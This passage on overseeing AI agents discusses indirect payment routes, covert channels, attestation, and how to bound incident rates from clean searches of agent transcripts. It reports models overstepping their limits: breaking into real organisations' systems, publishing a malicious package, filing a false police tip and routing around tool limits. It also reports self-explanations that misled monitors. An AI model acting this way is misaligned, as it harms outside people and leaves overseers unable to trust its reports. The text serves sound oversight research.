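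The agent may also cause a payment through a service it is allowed to use, in which case only permitted traffic would pass through the gateway. An agent with access to email but no payment credential could ask a clerk to pay invoice 118. If the agent can mark invoices as approved in the accounting software, and that software pays approved invoices every night, it can cause a payment without contacting the payment service.

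Revoking a credential doesn't undo actions already taken with it. An agent can revoke a shared payment token at any time, and Stripe will then refuse to create a payment with it, but this doesn't cancel a payment that the seller has already created. As with any withdrawn permission, a queued request can still go through if the service doesn't check the permission again when it pays.

### The confinement problem

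Finding every route is an old problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write to a file or send a message, but it could also hide information in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program could detect. It could even use file locks. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, one program can open and close a file while another keeps testing whether it is open, and each test transmits one bit.

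A program that could call no other program would be safe, but Lampson considered this rule quite impractical. He proposed instead that any untrusted program called by a confined one must also be confined. For invoice 118, the accounting software must either be under the same limits as the agent or be trustworthy enough not to pay at the agent's request. Trusted programs must block every channel, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

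Lampson's problem concerns leaks, which are harder to contain than payments. Anyone who can notice that a computer has slowed down can receive a leak, but only someone or something with authority over the company's money can make a payment. The overseer can therefore start from the bank's list of who has that authority and work backwards to what the agent could influence, without finding every channel out of the agent's machine. The overseer loses this advantage if the agent can see a credential that works elsewhere, such as the company's card number. If the agent leaks the number, somebody else can make the payment, and the leak may leave no trace.

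### What remote attestation proves

An auditor outside the company may doubt that the gateway runs the software that blocks payments. Remote attestation can help. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a scheme in which a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with a policy, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine.

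The evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check gives evidence that the system started with the approved software on genuine hardware. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware design, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer.

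*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to agents. A wrapper program inside the protected region runs a published safety check on the agent's inputs and outputs, and can also run it on the agent's tool calls. Each response comes with a signed statement that includes hashes of the wrapper and the response. The user can then confirm that the check ran without seeing the agent's own code.

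For invoice 118, attestation could show that the gateway started with a software version that refuses payment requests. It would not show that this version has no bugs, or that the agent had no other way to make the payment. If the list of blocked addresses is in a file that the hash doesn't cover, somebody could change the list without changing the hash.

The gateway's attestation also doesn't cover the payment service, so it can't show whether that service has an earlier request in its queue or accepts another credential for the same account. The service could attest to its own software, but the auditor would then need to know that this software handled every payment from the account.

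### Which actions are worth the cost

An overseer can always make a rule stricter without losing the safety property it guarantees. But Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs. For example, a rule that allows no runs guarantees that the company's agent never makes a payment, but it also stops the agent from doing anything else.

Most actions don't need such treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Claude made these judgements from limited context. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the irreversible share could be very different in an accounts department. At 0.8%, an agent that makes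 1,000 calls a week would put 8 in a queue for review, but an agent that pays 200 invoices a week would put at least 200 there, one for each payment.

People may not read a long queue carefully. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it. But interrupting the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent.

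Patil and colleagues propose sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much risk the user will accept. For example, their software could keep a copy of an email before deleting it. They suggest that a user might tolerate a pizza sent to the wrong address but not let a model deal with a bank. Holding an action makes most sense when it is rare, hard to reverse and harmful if wrong, as when an agent deletes data that has no backup or pays an account for the first time.

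If invoice 118 comes from a supplier the company has paid for years, a credential limited to that supplier and 480 dollars is probably enough, since the company can lose no more than the invoice amount through it. If the invoice names a new bank account, the company should hold the payment until somebody has phoned the supplier.

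## What would show that nothing happened across many runs?

A company that pays thousands of invoices through the same agent may want assurance about all the runs together, for example that the agent never made an unwanted payment. If no guarantee or limit covers every run, somebody has to search the records, and the claim "there were no other incidents" is only as reliable as that search. In 2026, Anthropic searched its own records several times for cases where its Claude models had acted on real systems without permission. Each search found new cases, although these contradicted the company's earlier statements less often than one might expect.

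### Anthropic's searches

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, and on July 30 it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. It grouped these six runs into three incidents.

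The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it noticed that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, together with the result of a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. The scan first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web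 addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. It found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

One month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious actions on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its own web tool.

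A false police tip also came to light that week. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic therefore did not know about it when it published the results of its wider scan.

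### What each statement claimed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) contains another negative result, from a search for models that had broken out of the company's sandboxes. The table lists it alongside the others.

| Date | What Anthropic examined | What it claimed | What the claim left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | It had identified three incidents | Incidents in other runs |
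| August 31 | Recent tests of unreleased models in its own sandbox software | No model had broken the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources | Tests that partners ran, and access through a misconfiguration |
| September 9 | About 481 million transcripts | The scan had found no further case as severe as the four known ones | Less severe actions, and runs outside the scan |
| October 9 | Four kinds of action in tests and internal use | The cases identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact | Cases it had not yet identified |

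The fourth incident is consistent with the July claim, because Anthropic had said only that it had identified three incidents. But a reader could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the 141,006 runs included every cybersecurity test with internet access. In September, Anthropic described them more carefully as runs in which it "believed" Claude could have obtained access. The July statement that the earliest incidents dated to April was also true of the three identified by then, but the fourth was older.

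The October cases don't contradict the September claim if one accepts Anthropic's judgement that they were "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective". That judgement is about the models' conduct and the security risk, whereas the Philadelphia police, in the statement that Fortune quotes, were concerned about victims, grieving families and investigators. Somebody who thinks a false murder tip is as serious as a break-in could reject the September claim if the scan included that run. It helps if the searchers define "severe" before they start, because a threshold chosen afterwards can exclude whatever they found.

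Anthropic already knew of one serious case outside the scan. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The September report explicitly left this case for later. "No other cases" therefore referred only to the transcripts in the scan.

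### Runs missing from the search

A search can't find incidents in runs it doesn't cover. In July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search a large volume of transcripts because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. This let Anthropic notify the affected organisations within days, but the search left out the runs that contained the fourth incident.

To catch an omission like this, the searchers need a list of runs from a source other than the search, such as the billing records for the model's computing time. Reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it. If the bills show 10,200 runs and the search covered 10,000, somebody has to account for the other 200. This is the same problem as an incomplete log, except that whole runs are missing instead of single entries.

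A filter can leave runs out too. The first stage of the September scan looked for web addresses, and Claude reviewed only the 2% of transcripts that passed it. That filter makes sense in a search for break-ins over the internet, but it would work badly for the company with the invoices. A transcript there might show only a call to a payment tool, the supplier's name and an amount, with no web address.

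Routine monitoring had not covered these tests well either. Anthropic says that before the July incidents it monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The largest gap was in evaluations that outside partners ran.

### Incidents that a reviewer sees but does not recognise

A reviewer can also read the transcript of an incident and miss it, because the transcript includes the model's own explanation of events. During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements as sincere, writing that Claude "believed" the package registry was part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely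 on what Claude said it believed".

It changed its view partly because of an experiment in which the researchers showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model interpreted the same evidence differently during the task, even though it could recognise it in isolation.

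Software that reads the model's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that review finished transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A reviewer who first read only the actions and tool results would be less exposed to this problem, though the reasoning can still help explain an incident once somebody has found it.

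Asking the agent at the end of every run whether it had affected anything real would not have been a reliable substitute. When Anthropic's researchers paused the PyPI run at different points and asked, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real-world impact peaked at about 88%, soon after the model committed to the plan. It was near zero when the model published the package and about 30% towards the end. In another comparison, describing the question as private raised the share from 13% to 27%.

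People make mistakes at this stage too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Those warnings were about environments rather than incidents, but reviewers of a large scan face a similar temptation to dismiss what is flagged. If a second stage wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read 9,200 harmless ones.

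### Effects that left no trace in the transcript

Even a perfect reader of every transcript would miss some effects. A harness may silently repeat a payment, or a request may take effect after the transcript ends. In the PyPI incident, the malicious code was publicly available for about an hour. A machine that installed it but blocked outgoing connections would have sent nothing back to the model, so the transcript might not have shown the installation.

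In such cases, the transcript can at least reveal the attempt. A reader who sees in it that a package was published knows to ask PyPI who downloaded it. The transcript would not show an extra payment that the harness made by itself, so the company would also have to check the payment service's ledger.

### What a clean search says about the rate

Suppose the company picks *n* runs at random, searches them with a detector that never misses, and finds no incident. If incidents occur in a share *p* of all runs, independently of one another, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

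(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At any higher rate, the search would have found at least one incident more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million.

Real detectors miss things. If the detector catches a share *s* of incidents, a random run produces a finding with probability *ps*, and the bound becomes

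*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*).

With 10,000 runs and a detector that catches 80% of incidents, this upper bound on the incident rate is 3/8,000. If the agent then does a million similar runs, the clean search is compatible with a rate that would produce up to about 375 incidents.

| Share of incidents the detector catches | Upper bound per million runs, after 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300 |
| 80% | 375 |
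| 50% | 600 |
| 10% | 3,000 |

The true number could still be zero. The bound is the highest rate that is still plausible after the search. Lowering it to one in a million with the 80% detector would take 3.75 million randomly chosen runs.

Effects that leave no trace also lower *s*. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the incidents that appear in transcripts, but a quarter of all incidents never appear there. It then catches only 60% of the total, and the bound rises to 500 in a million.

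The runs searched must also resemble the runs the claim covers. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, where AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs by various models. Neither figure is a general rate for Claude. Ten thousand clean runs in which an agent paid known suppliers would be weak evidence of what it does with invoices from strangers.

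The formula also assumes that incidents don't cluster, but they tend to. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, and four of the seven runs involved were repeats of one test against one target. Suppose the company's 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 runs in each of 100 software set-ups, and a faulty set-up causes an incident every time. The company has then effectively checked only 100 set-ups, and up to about 3% of all set-ups could be faulty. A million runs spread evenly over new set-ups could then produce about 30,000 incidents, far more than 300.

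The formula also can't show that incidents are almost impossible across the 481 million transcripts, because Anthropic did not draw the transcripts at random from a larger collection and the scan did find incidents. The number it missed depends on how likely the detector was to catch each one. Finding four would suggest a total of about five if that chance was 80%, or about eight if it was 50%.

### Testing the detector

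Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the September scan worked. A detector that catches a share *s* of incidents finds all four with probability *s*⁴, which is 5% when *s* is about 0.47. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the detector's sensitivity is therefore only 47%. At that sensitivity, the upper bound on the incident rate after 10,000 clean random runs would be about 630 in a million.

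Even the 47% depends on the known incidents being typical of all incidents. They probably aren't, because they are the ones that earlier searches found. Anthropic also knew about all four when it began the wider scan, and it is easier to build a detector for a kind of incident one has already seen.

A better test is to plant cases. Someone outside the search team prepares transcripts that contain incidents, mixes them with the real ones, and counts how many the detector finds. If it finds all of them, the lower bound on its sensitivity depends on how many were planted.

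| Planted cases, all found | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If the detector missed one of the 59, the bound would fall to about 92%.

The planted cases have to pass through every stage. If a filter lets through 90% of incidents and a reviewer recognises 90% of those, the process catches 81% overall, but testing only the reviewer would give a figure of 90%. The planted cases also have to be difficult in the ways that real incidents are. A short transcript in which a model says it is robbing a bank tests very little. The incident runs that Anthropic describes lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 published its package roughly 1,400 actions into its run, after saying many times that none of it was real.

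Anthropic built a simulated exercise, modelled on the incidents, that could supply such material. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in it roughly 80% of the time. The transcripts would contain a model's own justifications instead of a tester's imitation of them. But they would all come from one family of scenarios, so a detector could do well on them and still miss an unwanted payment or a false police tip.

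### Outside investigators

Anthropic found the missed runs before METR had reported anything about the transcripts. Preparing the records for METR, an outsider, gave Anthropic a reason to check whether the set was complete.

The agreement that Anthropic announced in September lets METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access is much better than receiving only the transcripts that the company considers relevant, because an investigator who sees only those cannot discover what the company left out.

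METR has since published two other assessments of Anthropic. They address different questions and don't report the results of the incident investigation, but they illustrate how much an outside opinion depends on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. Such a review can find a weak argument in a company's report, but not an incident that the company failed to notice.

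The evaluators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. If a report on incidents were redacted in the same way, readers would learn what an outside investigator had concluded, but they could not judge the search for themselves. It would help if the investigator could at least publish how many runs it covered, how it chose them and how many planted cases it found.

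### Why affected services may stay silent

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent did no harm. As of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic still learned of that attack from its own review.

The Philadelphia police website had the tip in its records from July 18. According to Fortune, the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Until then, they had no reason to look for the tip in their records and no way of knowing that an AI company's test had produced it.

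The formula for a clean search gives a rough limit on how common incidents could be when no one complains. If one affected service in ten would notice an incident and report it in time, then after 10,000 runs without a complaint there could still be about 3,000 incidents per million runs. An overseer can raise the share of incidents reported by telling the services what to search for, such as the times of the agent's requests, the network addresses they came from and the text they contained. The Philadelphia police, for example, found the false tip in their own records once they knew to look for it.
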